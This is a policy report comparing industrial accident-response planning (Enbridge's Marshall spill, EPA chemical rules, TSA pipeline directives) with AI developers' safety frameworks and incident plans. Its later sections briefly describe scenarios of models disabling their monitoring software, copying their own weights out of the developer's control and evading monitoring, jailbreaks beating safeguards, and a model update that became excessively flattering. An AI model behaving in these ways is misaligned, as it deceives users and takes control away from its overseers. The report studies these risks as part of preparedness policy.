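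Enbridge's response plan assumed a worst case of 1,111,152 gallons, so this spill was also smaller than the one in the plan. But the company had calculated that figure by assuming the control room would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight minutes, and the leak went undiscovered for more than 17 hours.

The pipeline could carry 12.6 million gallons a day, so the eight minutes of pumping that the plan assumed would add only about 70,000 gallons to a spill. Nearly all of the oil in Enbridge's worst case therefore came from the pipe draining after the pumps had stopped. The Marshall spill was roughly as large as that worst case, but pumping accounted for 81 per cent of the oil that escaped. Operators had misread the leak alarms as a harmless gap in the column of oil and restarted the pipeline twice.

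Enbridge had a rule that should have prevented this, which required operators to shut the pipeline down if they couldn't explain an alarm within ten minutes. The NTSB found that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. Staff also took the lack of phone calls from Marshall as a sign that nothing had leaked. Residents had made eight emergency calls about the smell over 14 hours, but firefighters looked for natural gas, found none and did not contact Enbridge.

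The first four responders laid absorbent barriers across a fast-flowing creek, although these work only in still or slow water. The plan itself described floating barriers as ineffective in fast, shallow streams. An underflow dam works better there, holding back the floating oil while water passes through a pipe underneath. Enbridge's emergency trailer carried no materials for building one, so responders improvised their first dam from surplus pipe that happened to be at the local workshop.

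Outside help was slow as well. The plan named two contractors, one in Minneapolis and the other near Houston. The first crew needed 10 to 11 hours to drive to Marshall and arrived the day after the discovery. The second arrived two days after that. Both had told Enbridge that they could not respond quickly without using local companies, but the plan included no agreements with any. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials gave Enbridge the names of some local contractors.

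The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the regulator in this case, required help to arrive in three waves, which in most areas meant within 12, 36 and 60 hours. It did not specify how much help, so Enbridge decided for itself. The NTSB objected that this let the industry dictate what an adequate response was and then judge whether it had met the requirement. EPA and Coast Guard rules issued under the same 1990 Act would have required Enbridge to have enough equipment to recover 78,750 gallons a day within 12 hours and 180,012 gallons a day within 60.

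PHMSA also had very few people to read the plans.

| Office | Staff | Plans to oversee |
|---|---|---|
| PHMSA | 1.5 employees | About 450 |
| EPA, Region 6 | 27 employees, contractors and response coordinators | 1,700 |
| Coast Guard, Boston | 7 or 8 inspectors and trainees | 45 |

On 1 April 2010 Enbridge sent PHMSA a 16-part questionnaire affirming that its own plan was adequate. PHMSA approved the plan on 15 April without asking for anything more. The NTSB concluded that a thorough review would have led PHMSA to reject it. In 2008 PHMSA received about $1.5 million more than the EPA from the federal oil spill fund, yet the EPA ran a much stronger programme with site audits and unannounced drills, so a lack of money does not fully explain PHMSA's small staff.

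After the Deepwater Horizon spill, Enbridge had one more chance to find the problems in its plan. In June 2010 PHMSA told pipeline companies to check that their plans still provided enough resources for a worst case. Enbridge replied on 21 July, four days before the pipeline ruptured, that its plan was complete and appropriate.

According to the NTSB, the causes that made the damage worse included Enbridge's failure to secure enough trained responders, PHMSA's lack of guidance and PHMSA's approval of a deficient plan. Letting Enbridge write its own plan does not seem to have been the whole problem, since it wrote a sensible ten-minute rule and an accurate warning about floating barriers. But its staff ignored the rule, its managers bought the wrong equipment despite the warning, and PHMSA checked neither.

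### A worst case with fixed assumptions

The US rule on chemical accidents, 40 CFR Part 68, gives the regulator more control over which accidents companies plan for. The EPA issued the rule in 1996 for sites that hold large quantities of listed toxic or flammable substances. Companies must estimate how far the harm from an accidental release could spread. Most must do this for both a worst case and a more likely "alternative" scenario.

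The EPA fixes most of the assumptions for the worst case, partly so that officials can compare sites. Its *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) sets out the differences.

| Assumption | Worst case | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The largest release from a single vessel or pipe | The company's choice, as long as it is more likely and, where possible, still causes harm beyond the site |
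| Weather | Wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, which keep a toxic cloud concentrated | Typical weather for the site, or a standard wind of 3 metres per second |
| Safeguards | Only passive ones, such as walls and dikes | Active ones too, such as sprinklers and remotely operated valves |
| Height of a toxic release | Ground level | Whatever fits the scenario |

For both events, the company calculates the distance to an "endpoint". For a toxic cloud, this is roughly the point where the cloud has thinned enough that a short exposure should no longer cause serious injury. Endpoints for fires and explosions are based on heat and blast pressure.

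EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2000), a chapter of its guidance for warehouses, gives figures for a simple case in which a warehouse stores sulfur dioxide, a toxic gas, in cylinders that hold 150 pounds each.

1. The worst case is the complete loss of one cylinder. The company does not have to explain how this might happen and can't dismiss it as unlikely.
2. The rule assumes that the gas escapes over ten minutes, which gives a release rate of 15 pounds a minute.
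3. The endpoint for sulfur dioxide is 0.0078 milligrams per litre of air.
4. The EPA's tables give a distance of 0.7 miles in open country. In a built-up or wooded area it is 0.3 miles, because obstacles stir the air and dilute the gas faster.

If anyone lives within that distance, the company must also analyse an alternative scenario. It might choose one in which a forklift truck damages a cylinder's valve and the gas leaks slowly on an ordinary day. The rule, which J. J. Keller (2022) reproduces, requires companies to consider events such as releases from transfer hoses. The company could also assume that an alarm and a quick repair would limit the leak. The danger zone would be smaller, but the scenario would raise more practical questions, such as who approaches the cylinder and whether the neighbours should stay indoors.

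The official worst case can be smaller than the largest possible release. Warehouses that handle sulfur dioxide may hold 100 to 200 cylinders, but the worst case under the rule involves only one. The EPA acknowledges that a company may well be able to think of a larger release. It recommends that companies consider damage to several containers as an alternative scenario, if that is credible, but they can choose from many milder events instead.

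The EPA strongly urges companies and communities not to rely on the worst-case results when they plan for emergencies. The assumed weather is rare and seldom lasts long, and estimates beyond about 6 to 10 miles are very coarse. The EPA considers the alternative scenario a better basis for planning. Local officials can still use the worst case to decide which sites need attention first. A process whose worst case would reach no members of the public may also qualify for lighter requirements, including an exemption from the alternative scenario.

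This division of work is sensible because a company can't make its site look safer by assuming a helpful wind, but it can still plan its response around an accident that its own engineers find realistic. The weakness is that a company can choose an alternative scenario that its existing plan already handles well. The company also plans the response. If its employees won't respond to a release themselves, it can rely on the local fire service, provided it coordinates with the service beforehand.

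The rest of the rule has changed repeatedly. The EPA added requirements in 2017, removed or weakened some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024, according to its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, proposes cutting back the 2024 version, including by changing the duty to analyse safer technologies. The EPA later extended the comment period to 11 May. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane said in August that it expected a final rule before the end of the year.

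The EPA says it wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the current rule has reduced accidental releases or would do so. That test is fair for requirements aimed at frequent small leaks but much less fair for those aimed at rare disasters, because gathering such data might take decades even if the rule is very good. The UK has had the same difficulty measuring what safety cases achieved.

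### Event, actions or review?

Two of the three companies clearly planned for the wrong event. Occidental set aside the possibility of a long fire fed by a gas pipeline, and Enbridge assumed that its control room would notice any leak within minutes. BP's worst-case flow was more than large enough, but its plan left out the difficulty of stopping a well 1,500 metres down. A regulator that only ordered BP to assume a bigger spill would have made no difference.

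BP's written actions failed most badly. Its plan had no workable way to close the well and greatly overstated how much oil its contractors could collect. Enbridge's plan relied on distant contractors and unsuitable equipment, but some of the worst mistakes at Marshall happened because people did not follow the company's written procedures. Following the ten-minute rule would probably have prevented most of the spill.

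Weak review contributed to all three planning failures, though it did not cause the accidents and the companies were responsible for their own plans. A competent reader could have spotted the walruses in BP's plan or checked the driving time from Minneapolis in Enbridge's within a few days. More detailed rules would have helped such a reader only up to a point. The NTSB wanted PHMSA to adopt the Coast Guard's and EPA's figures for recovery capacity, which would have exposed the gaps in Enbridge's plan. But BP's plan had an impressive figure for recovery capacity, and the MMS accepted it.

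A volume in barrels or gallons also left out important details of the event. The depth of the well mattered most at Macondo, while at Marshall it was how long the leak went unnoticed and how fast the creek was flowing. An AI regulator that told developers to plan for "theft of model weights" would leave out the same kind of detail, such as whether the thief had been inside the network for an hour or a month.

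## When is it better to leave planning to the operator, and when to specify it?

In July 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, told US pipeline companies which cybersecurity measures to take. In July 2022, it instead told them which results to achieve and let them choose the measures. The regulator, the companies and the threat were much the same throughout, so the episode helps test the general arguments for each approach.

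### The pipeline directives

In May 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline serving the East Coast for about a week. Until then TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline security. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that TSA did not track which companies adopted them and that critics called them unenforceable.

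TSA issued its first directive that month, under emergency powers that let it skip public comment. Operators of critical pipelines had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator available at all hours, report incidents within 12 hours and look for gaps in their defences. A second directive, in July, went much further, requiring "an array of specified mitigation measures", according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), as well as a response plan and a yearly outside review of each company's system design. TSA sent it straight to the companies and restricted its publication, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Issues Second Security Directive for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2021) reported.

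Within weeks, seven trade associations, including GPA Midstream (2021), warned TSA that prescriptive measures on tight deadlines could disrupt pipelines or make them less safe, because TSA did not know what protections each company already had. They also complained that TSA had not answered their technical questions as the deadlines approached. The associations had worked with TSA for nearly two decades under much looser oversight and had an obvious interest in returning to it.

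But the complaint also had a technical basis. According to Duo's *TSA Updates Security Requirements For Pipeline Operators*, operators said the directive imposed practices from information technology (the office network) on operational technology (the computers that run pumps and valves). An office computer can usually restart during the day to install an update, but a computer that controls the pressure in a fuel line may have to wait.

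TSA changed some deadlines for software updates in December 2021 and replaced its whole approach in July 2022. The new directive requires four outcomes. Companies must separate their networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if hackers get into the office systems. They must also keep unauthorised people out of critical systems, monitor those systems continuously, and install security updates in good time. Each company writes a plan with its own measures and schedule, and must follow it once TSA approves it.

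TSA (2022) described the new measures as performance-based, but they are a mixture. Someone has to judge what "in a timely manner" means for a given system, unlike the temperature limit for a reactor's fuel tubes. The directive also lists issues that every plan must address, and the requirement to write a plan is management-based. TSA therefore had less work specifying measures but had to judge about a hundred different plans. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022), companies had until 25 October 2022 to submit their plans, but TSA had no deadline for reviewing them, and the older prescriptive requirements still applied in the meantime.

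The performance-based approach has lasted. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* continued it in 2024, and the next version took effect on 3 May 2025, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (January 2026) still describes the requirements as mandatory, including a test of each response plan at least once a year. It estimates that the paperwork, including some voluntary security reviews, takes 100 respondents a total of 80,231 hours a year, or about 800 hours each.

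TSA proposed a permanent version in November 2024, in *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*. It would cover 115 pipeline facilities and systems. TSA had not finalised it by June 2026, so five years after the Colonial attack the rules still depended on emergency powers. The Congressional Research Service expects that President Trump's order to reduce regulatory burdens could delay or narrow the proposal.

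The episode shows that a regulator writing detailed measures in a hurry can choose ones that don't suit the systems they apply to. It's unclear whether the companies' own choices made pipelines safer, because the Department of Homeland Security's account gives TSA's reasons for the change but no figures on attacks under either version.

### The case for letting operators write the plan

People who want operators to write their own plans usually argue first that operators know their systems best. The trade associations made this argument to TSA, and the trouble with operational technology suggests they were at least partly right. An AI developer likewise knows its own filters and which customers would lose an essential service if a model went offline, while a regulator would have to ask for this information.

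However, an operator can know its system well without knowing how it will fail. Enbridge knew its pipeline and still assumed that its control room would spot any leak within minutes. AI developers are in a weaker position than a pipeline company because they don't fully understand the models they have built. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) concede in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. A developer's knowledge is therefore a good reason to let it choose the actions in a plan, but a weaker reason to let it choose which events the plan covers.

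Technology also changes faster than rules do. TSA needed a year to correct its emergency directive, even though it could act without public comment, and it first sought comments on a permanent rule in 2022. A rule that told AI developers which kind of filter to use could be out of date before it took effect. But a rule can keep requiring the same result while the methods change, as TSA did when it dropped its prescribed measures and kept its original security objectives. Companies' own plans go out of date too. BP's plan, for example, listed a scientist who had died as an expert to call.

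One remedy is to make a developer's analysis expire. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety document that allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, plus a set amount of further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer has to write a new document. A regulator could apply the same condition to a response plan without knowing anything about the next model.

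Uniform instructions are also wasteful because companies differ. Some pipeline operators share their cybersecurity with parent companies in other countries or with businesses that own no pipelines. The associations said these operators had to guess whether the directive covered their finance and personnel networks, and might be spending money there that did nothing to protect the pipeline. TSA could hardly have written separate instructions for each of about a hundred operators.

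This matters less for frontier AI, where there are few enough companies for a regulator to study each one. The differences between companies also affect some parts of a plan more than others. Any developer that keeps its model weights private could have them stolen, so two developers can plan for the same theft even though they might need different steps to cut off the thief's access.

The last claim is that people are more likely to follow a plan they wrote themselves. This is plausible, because people who helped write a procedure are more likely to understand the reasons for it, and an outsider's procedure can require steps that don't work on the night shift. But there is little direct evidence for the claim here, and Enbridge's staff regularly ignored their own company's ten-minute rule. A company's plan may also be the work of a lawyer at head office. The engineer who has to shut down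 a model at 3 a.m. may never have seen the plan, and would probably learn more from rehearsing it than from knowing a colleague wrote it.

### The case for setting events and objectives

A company does not bear all the harm its systems cause, so it has too little reason to prepare for that harm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies this point to the preparations that let developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments respond together. A developer that keeps engineers on standby, or slows a release to set up a shared procedure, pays the full cost. The benefits go largely to its competitors and the public, so each company would rather leave these preparations to the others.

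Mengesha gives two further reasons for underinvestment. First, a company that publishes exactly what would make it stop a model gives up some freedom to decide later and some bargaining power with regulators and rivals. Second, the company has to choose the threshold, which is risky. Too many false alarms make people stop believing the warnings and press for looser standards, while too high a threshold lets harm build up unnoticed. A company can avoid both problems, at least for a while, by keeping its plan vague.

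An order to prepare does not give a company a reason to prepare well, so the company may do only enough to pass inspection. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can encourage such box-ticking. But companies can also tick boxes in plans they write themselves, as Enbridge did with its questionnaire for PHMSA. Better checking would help under either approach, and an objective at least gives the checker something to measure.

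Companies that choose their own events can also choose convenient ones. They need not do this dishonestly. Managers naturally picture the accidents that their existing teams can handle, and developers' safety policies tend to divide hazards into categories such as cyber and biological risks. Mengesha lists events that fall between these categories or outside them:

- a cyberattack that disables the safety procedures of a biology laboratory
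- AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, committing crimes on a large scale
- a model that copies itself out of the developer's control but fails to improve itself, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is
- serious psychological harm among vulnerable people who use a model for a long time

Mengesha found no explicit triggers or response procedures for such cases in developers' policies. A regulator could simply require them.

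The regulator's list may be no better, though. It can omit an event nobody in the agency thought of, or keep an outdated one because removing it takes a formal procedure. Companies may also stop looking for other risks once they have covered everything on the list. Before the Fukushima accident, the Japanese regulator and TEPCO both planned for too small a tsunami. Underestimating a rare disaster is easier with AI, because there is no historical record of one to consult.

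Plans built on different events are also hard to compare, so Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file what they would do in a given scenario, what evidence would trigger action, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicting plans. Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that did nothing when its trigger was met might forfeit a bond.

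Common scenarios would make the written answers comparable, but a company can still promise a team it doesn't have. Mengesha acknowledges this, along with the risk that filing a plan would give everyone false confidence. BP's figure for oil recovery was easy to compare with other companies' figures but badly wrong. The proposal therefore depends on rehearsals and on checks of the promised people and equipment.

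Governments also know about threats that companies do not. TSA's head told a Senate committee on 27 July 2021 that its directive was urgent because of further threat information. The associations replied that potentially affected companies had not received this information and could not prepare for threats nobody had told them about. TSA had offered a secret briefing, but only to a limited group of associations in Washington.

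The associations took this as a reason for the government to share its intelligence and let operators design the defences. It is also a reason for the government to write the scenario, since a scenario can describe what an attacker will do without revealing how the government found out. The NRC similarly gives nuclear operators restricted details of the attackers they must defend against. For AI, an intelligence agency might know that a foreign service had recruited staff at technology companies, but have good reasons not to name the service or the companies. A scenario could still assume that an employee is helping the thief.

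But an official who knows the attacker may know very little about the target. The government's urgency about pipelines may have been entirely justified, but some of the measures it chose were unsuitable. An agency that writes scenarios needs to test them on the people who run the systems, which gives those people a chance to weaken the scenarios, a concern the GAO raised about the nuclear threat description. Mengesha suggests an independent technical panel with rotating members, and notes that officials may also distort the list by adding threats that expand their own authority.

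TSA changed its approach after companies complained, but this seems closer to correcting a mistake than to giving in to industry. Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results-based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022) linked the change to feedback that many of the requirements were unworkable. TSA kept its objectives, gained the right to approve each company's plan and put the new directive online. However, outsiders could not easily compare the two versions while the first was restricted.

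### Five developers and one list

Some of this disagreement is about whether it is worse for each company to have its own blind spots or for all of them to share one. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off.

Suppose five developers each prepare for 70 per cent of the serious events that could happen, and each chooses independently which events to prepare for. The chance that all five are unprepared for a given event is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24 per cent. Now suppose a regulator writes a list that covers 85 per cent of events, and the developers prepare only for what is on it. Each developer misses fewer events than before, but the chance that all five are unprepared for a given event rises to 15 per cent because they all miss the same ones.

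The two approaches can be combined. If every developer covers the list and then independently finds half of the 15 per cent of events it leaves out, each misses 7.5 per cent of events. The chance that the list omits an event and all five developers miss it is 0.15 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.47 per cent.

These results assume that the developers think independently, but they hire from the same small group of people, read the same research and can copy each other's published policies. Four other oil companies had plans almost identical to BP's. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which all five developers think of exactly the same events.

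| Arrangement | Events that one developer misses | Events that all five miss if they think independently | Events that all five miss if they think alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate plans | 30% | 0.24% | 30% |
| Shared list only | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Shared list and separate additions | 7.5% | 0.47% | 7.5% |

The advantage of separate plans shrinks quickly if developers overlook the same events. Suppose that 5 per cent of events are ones that none of the five developers would think of, and that they miss other events independently. Each developer still misses 30 per cent of events, but the share that all five miss rises from 0.24 per cent to about 5.1 per cent.

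The combined arrangement holds up better, but it relies on developers to keep looking beyond the list. If the list made them complacent and each found only a tenth of the events missing from it, each would miss 13.5 per cent of all events, and about 8.9 per cent would appear in no developer's plan. A regulator could discourage complacency by requiring every developer to add events of its own and explain why it chose them.

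Which column matters most depends on the event. If a thief steals one company's weights, the public mainly needs that company to be prepared, so the first column matters most. The other two matter more when the same attack works against every developer at once, or when a prepared company can help an unprepared one, as US nuclear plants can with their shared pumps. The calculation also treats a company as either prepared or not, and treats all events as equally likely and equally harmful, although a list that covered 85 per cent of events would be poor if it left out the worst one.

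### Principles first, with a case to answer

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and adding rules later. In their proposal, the law would require developers to meet broad safety standards, regulators and outside experts would closely watch how they did so, and the government would urgently build up its own expertise. A few requirements could be specific from the beginning, and more would follow as people learned what worked.

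Schuett and colleagues state the assumptions behind their recommendation and accept that someone who rejects them might reasonably want more rules. They think AI risks are changing quickly and are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators lack expertise and information. They also think developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want close oversight. They assume, too, that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. That assumption is fairly safe for a company with a large legal department, but the pipeline companies complained about this kind of uncertainty, and a small new developer might too.

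Leaving planning to the operator mainly assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They often can, because finding a gap in a plan is easier than writing the whole plan. But regulators need enough staff to read the plans, which PHMSA did not have, and a very broad principle makes the plans harder to judge. An official deciding whether a developer is "adequately prepared for serious incidents" needs to know which incidents count, so naming some of them would help this approach work. A rule that names theft as an incident or sets a reporting deadline also goes out of date more slowly than an instruction about software.

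Safety cases, which the UK adopted for offshore platforms after Piper Alpha, would put more of the burden on developers. In Buhl and colleagues' version for AI, the developer argues that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, an independent party reviews the argument, and a board or regulator uses it to decide, for example, whether to allow a release. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. The developer must show that it followed its own safety policy and explain why following that policy keeps the risk acceptably low.

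In an example offered only as a sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer argues that its model is not capable of causing such an event, and supports this with tests, expert opinion and forecasts of how the model might improve. Testing could not confirm odds that low, so the reviewer would have to decide whether the tests covered the right dangers. The argument also fails once the model is capable of causing such an event. The developer must then argue that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, or that the model would not use its abilities to cause one, and both are harder to prove.

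Critics have long said that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the support for safety cases is mostly practitioners' opinion, as it is for those used on the UK's offshore platforms. They still favour safety cases, partly because these are flexible and draw on what developers know, which are the usual arguments for letting operators plan. Safety cases therefore share the usual weakness of operator planning, since a developer that overlooks an event in its plan may also overlook it in its safety case.

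A regulator could reduce that weakness by naming some of the events and setting the objective. It might require a developer to assume that a thief has already copied part of a model's weights, and to use drill results to argue that its staff would notice and stop the copying before the thief had the rest. The developer would still choose its alarms and methods. The regulator would need people who could find the weak step in an argument written by engineers who know the system better than they do. Buhl and colleagues count building that capacity among the main obstacles to using safety cases for AI.

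## What do AI developers' own response plans say?

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a company policy on how to assess and limit severe risks from its models. That month O'Brien and colleagues proposed that developers also prepare to restrict models already in use. They called these restrictions "deployment corrections". Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, but developers have said much less publicly about what they would do after something went wrong.

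### Correcting a model after release

The proposal has four stages, taken from cybersecurity. In the preparation stage, a developer works out what could go wrong, chooses the evidence that will trigger a response, writes the procedures and decides who may restrict the model. It also includes the right to impose restrictions in its contracts and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model is restricted. Staff then monitor the model and outside sources such as news reports. When a trigger is met, they choose a restriction and tell customers and the authorities. Afterwards they repair the model, restore service and correct the plan.

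O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A company raises the hourly limit on customers' requests to its model, which makes it practical to build agents that work on their own for long periods. Journalists discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. A separate network of agents is stealing trade secrets about US computer chips. The company's security team has a playbook for users who extend a model's capabilities in dangerous ways, so its manager calls an emergency meeting with the head of information security. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It raises the limit again several months later, once it has identified the culprits and added safeguards.

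The company in this story is fairly lucky, because journalists detected the problem and the company could reverse the recent settings change that caused it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that skilled attackers, or the models themselves, might evade monitoring, and that automated systems can fail very quickly.

They wanted each developer to set up a dedicated team, perhaps modelled on the security centres that many companies staff around the clock. They also wanted the industry and regulators to agree on a standard approach. Nearly three years later, Gekker and colleagues still described response practices as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". They called for separate, tested playbooks for developers, regulators and the companies that build products on the models.

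### What the frameworks cover

At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. The nine common elements it lists include capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on release and conditions for halting development, but not incident response.

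A developer's framework mainly governs decisions about building and releasing a model. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards if the model has it. The framework's usual trigger is therefore a test result, whereas a response plan needs triggers such as an unknown machine copying the weights. The two overlap because both must specify who can stop a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks differ in how far their measures go, for example in whether a developer might delete a model's weights or only pause.

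The table compares what five developers have published. It draws on METR's comparison, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), and a November 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy shown here. Meta's document dates from April 2026 and the others date from 2025, so all were written before the incidents of summer 2026.

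"Unpublished" means that the company says it has something but has not released the details. "No information" leaves open whether it has anything.

| Part of the plan | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |
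| Events or risks | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research; also security incidents and severe jailbreaks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control |
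| Triggers | "High" and "Critical" capabilities; incident thresholds unpublished | Capability thresholds | "Critical capability levels" | "High" and "Critical" risk; incident triggers unpublished | Test scores; for a shutdown, "material and unjustifiable" risk |
| Actions | Halt development at "Critical"; roll back a model or restrict its tools | Pause training, restrict access | Security and safeguards tailored to the risk | Restrict access to weights, release only with tested safeguards; incident actions unpublished | "May" shut the system down temporarily |
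| Decision-maker | Company leadership, which the board can overrule | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | No clear protocol |
| Outside notification | No information on notice to government | US government, if a model needs more than the basic safeguards | "Aims" to tell authorities about a serious unmitigated risk | Critical incidents, "as appropriate" | "May" notify law enforcement |
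| Exercises | No information | Promised | No information | No information | No information |

The companies say most about the risks they test for and least about exercises. Even their promises to notify governments mostly concern a model's abilities. Anthropic could have kept its promise without telling anyone about a theft of its model weights, although other rules might have required it to disclose one. The decision-makers the companies name mainly approve training and releases, which leaves unclear who may stop a model during an incident.

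Meta's framework is 44 pages long, but its section on incident response is two sentences. They say that the company must prepare for unexpected events as well as ongoing operations, and that it has a "comprehensive global incident response program" that identifies incidents and reports critical ones as appropriate. The section doesn't explain what Meta would do if someone stole a model.

Some of these documents now have legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet this requirement. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive.

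### How Meta chooses its events

Meta's framework is a good example of a developer choosing its own postulated events. It starts with catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the ways in which a model could help bring them about. An outcome qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- Meta can trace a plausible path to it and simulate at least part of that path.
- The harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
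- Nobody could cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, without general-purpose AI.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

One of Meta's cyber scenarios shows the process from start to finish.

1. The outcome is that AI makes it easier or cheaper to launch a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss.
2. In the threat scenario, an attacker breaks into an organisation with typical security for its kind, then demands a ransom or steals its most important intellectual property. AI makes this much cheaper or quicker.
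3. Meta lists abilities that the model would need, such as planning an intrusion without setting off alarms and writing malware that security software fails to detect.
4. It tests the model on simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower".
5. A model that does better gets a provisional "high" rating and faces harder tests. Breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish, without triggering an alert, would be enough to confirm the rating.
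6. Meta then releases the model only if safeguards bring the risk back down to "moderate or lower".

Meta's framework is more concrete than most. Of the twelve frameworks they assessed, Stelling and colleagues scored an earlier version of it highest for modelling risks. Someone who disagrees with Meta can point to the step that seems wrong, which is hard to do with a promise to prevent "severe harm".

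But Meta designed these scenarios to help it decide whether to release a model, and they leave out most of what a response team would need, such as when the company notices the attack, which safeguards have already failed and how many customers depend on the model. The four conditions also exclude events that a response plan should cover, such as a break-in that an ordinary hacker could have managed without AI, or harm that builds up slowly. Meta says that its other safety processes deal with catastrophic harms that don't meet the four conditions.

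For loss of control, Meta looks at failures of the controls rather than trying to list the final harms, because it thinks many of those harms are unforeseeable. In one scenario, a model disables the software that monitors it. In another, models gain new abilities faster than the company can test them. Meta puts a model copying its own weights out of the company on a separate list of dangers it considers too poorly understood to assess rigorously.

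That is a reasonable way to choose tests but a poor one for drills, because staff can practise finding and isolating an escaped model without knowing how likely an escape is. The EPA's chemical rule similarly requires a warehouse to assume that a cylinder has emptied, whatever the cause.

Meta's release standards also give it a reason to plan for failed safeguards. In Meta's illustrative example, a model with dangerous biological knowledge should refuse, or answer safely, at least 80 per cent of the requests in a particular test. The minimum falls to 40 per cent when testers use typical methods of attack. A model could therefore pass this part of the assessment even if attackers got past its safeguards on more than half of the requests. Meta also requires other evidence and may set a higher standard for a more dangerous model, but it should still expect some jailbreaks to succeed.

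Like the NRC, Meta withholds some details of its scenarios for security reasons. But Meta chooses its own scenarios and decides when to consult outside experts, and its framework doesn't require an outside body to approve the scenarios.

### Plans that outsiders cannot read

The Future of Life Institute looked for each developer's framework for reporting serious incidents and recorded "No information found" for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This finding covers only what the companies had made public, so they may have had unpublished frameworks.

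OpenAI said it had formal response plans for key areas of its operations, including protocols specific to AI safety incidents. These covered thresholds for escalating a problem, people to lead the response and on-call staff. The company could return to an older version of a model worldwide, or restrict features such as tool use. It had returned to an older version of GPT-4o, then one of its main models, after an update made the model excessively flattering.

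That rollback is evidence that one of the actions works in practice. But it was a fairly easy case, because OpenAI still controlled the model, had a good version to return to and faced no attacker.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, gave the most detailed answer. It said that it could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported at least one full live drill, a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular risks. Yet Stelling and colleagues list Z.ai among the companies that promised a framework in Seoul but did not publish one. Z.ai's answers are unverified, and a company has every reason to make itself look prepared in a survey. If the answers are accurate, though, Z.ai has made preparations that someone looking only for a published framework would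 miss.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. An attacker who knew how much copying would trigger an alarm could stay just below that amount, and could use a list of on-call staff to choose whom to deceive. These reasons don't apply to the number of drills a company holds each year or the job title of the person who can shut down a model. A regulator could also still read the full plan in confidence.

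### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, which means that much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what a competitor has already written down.

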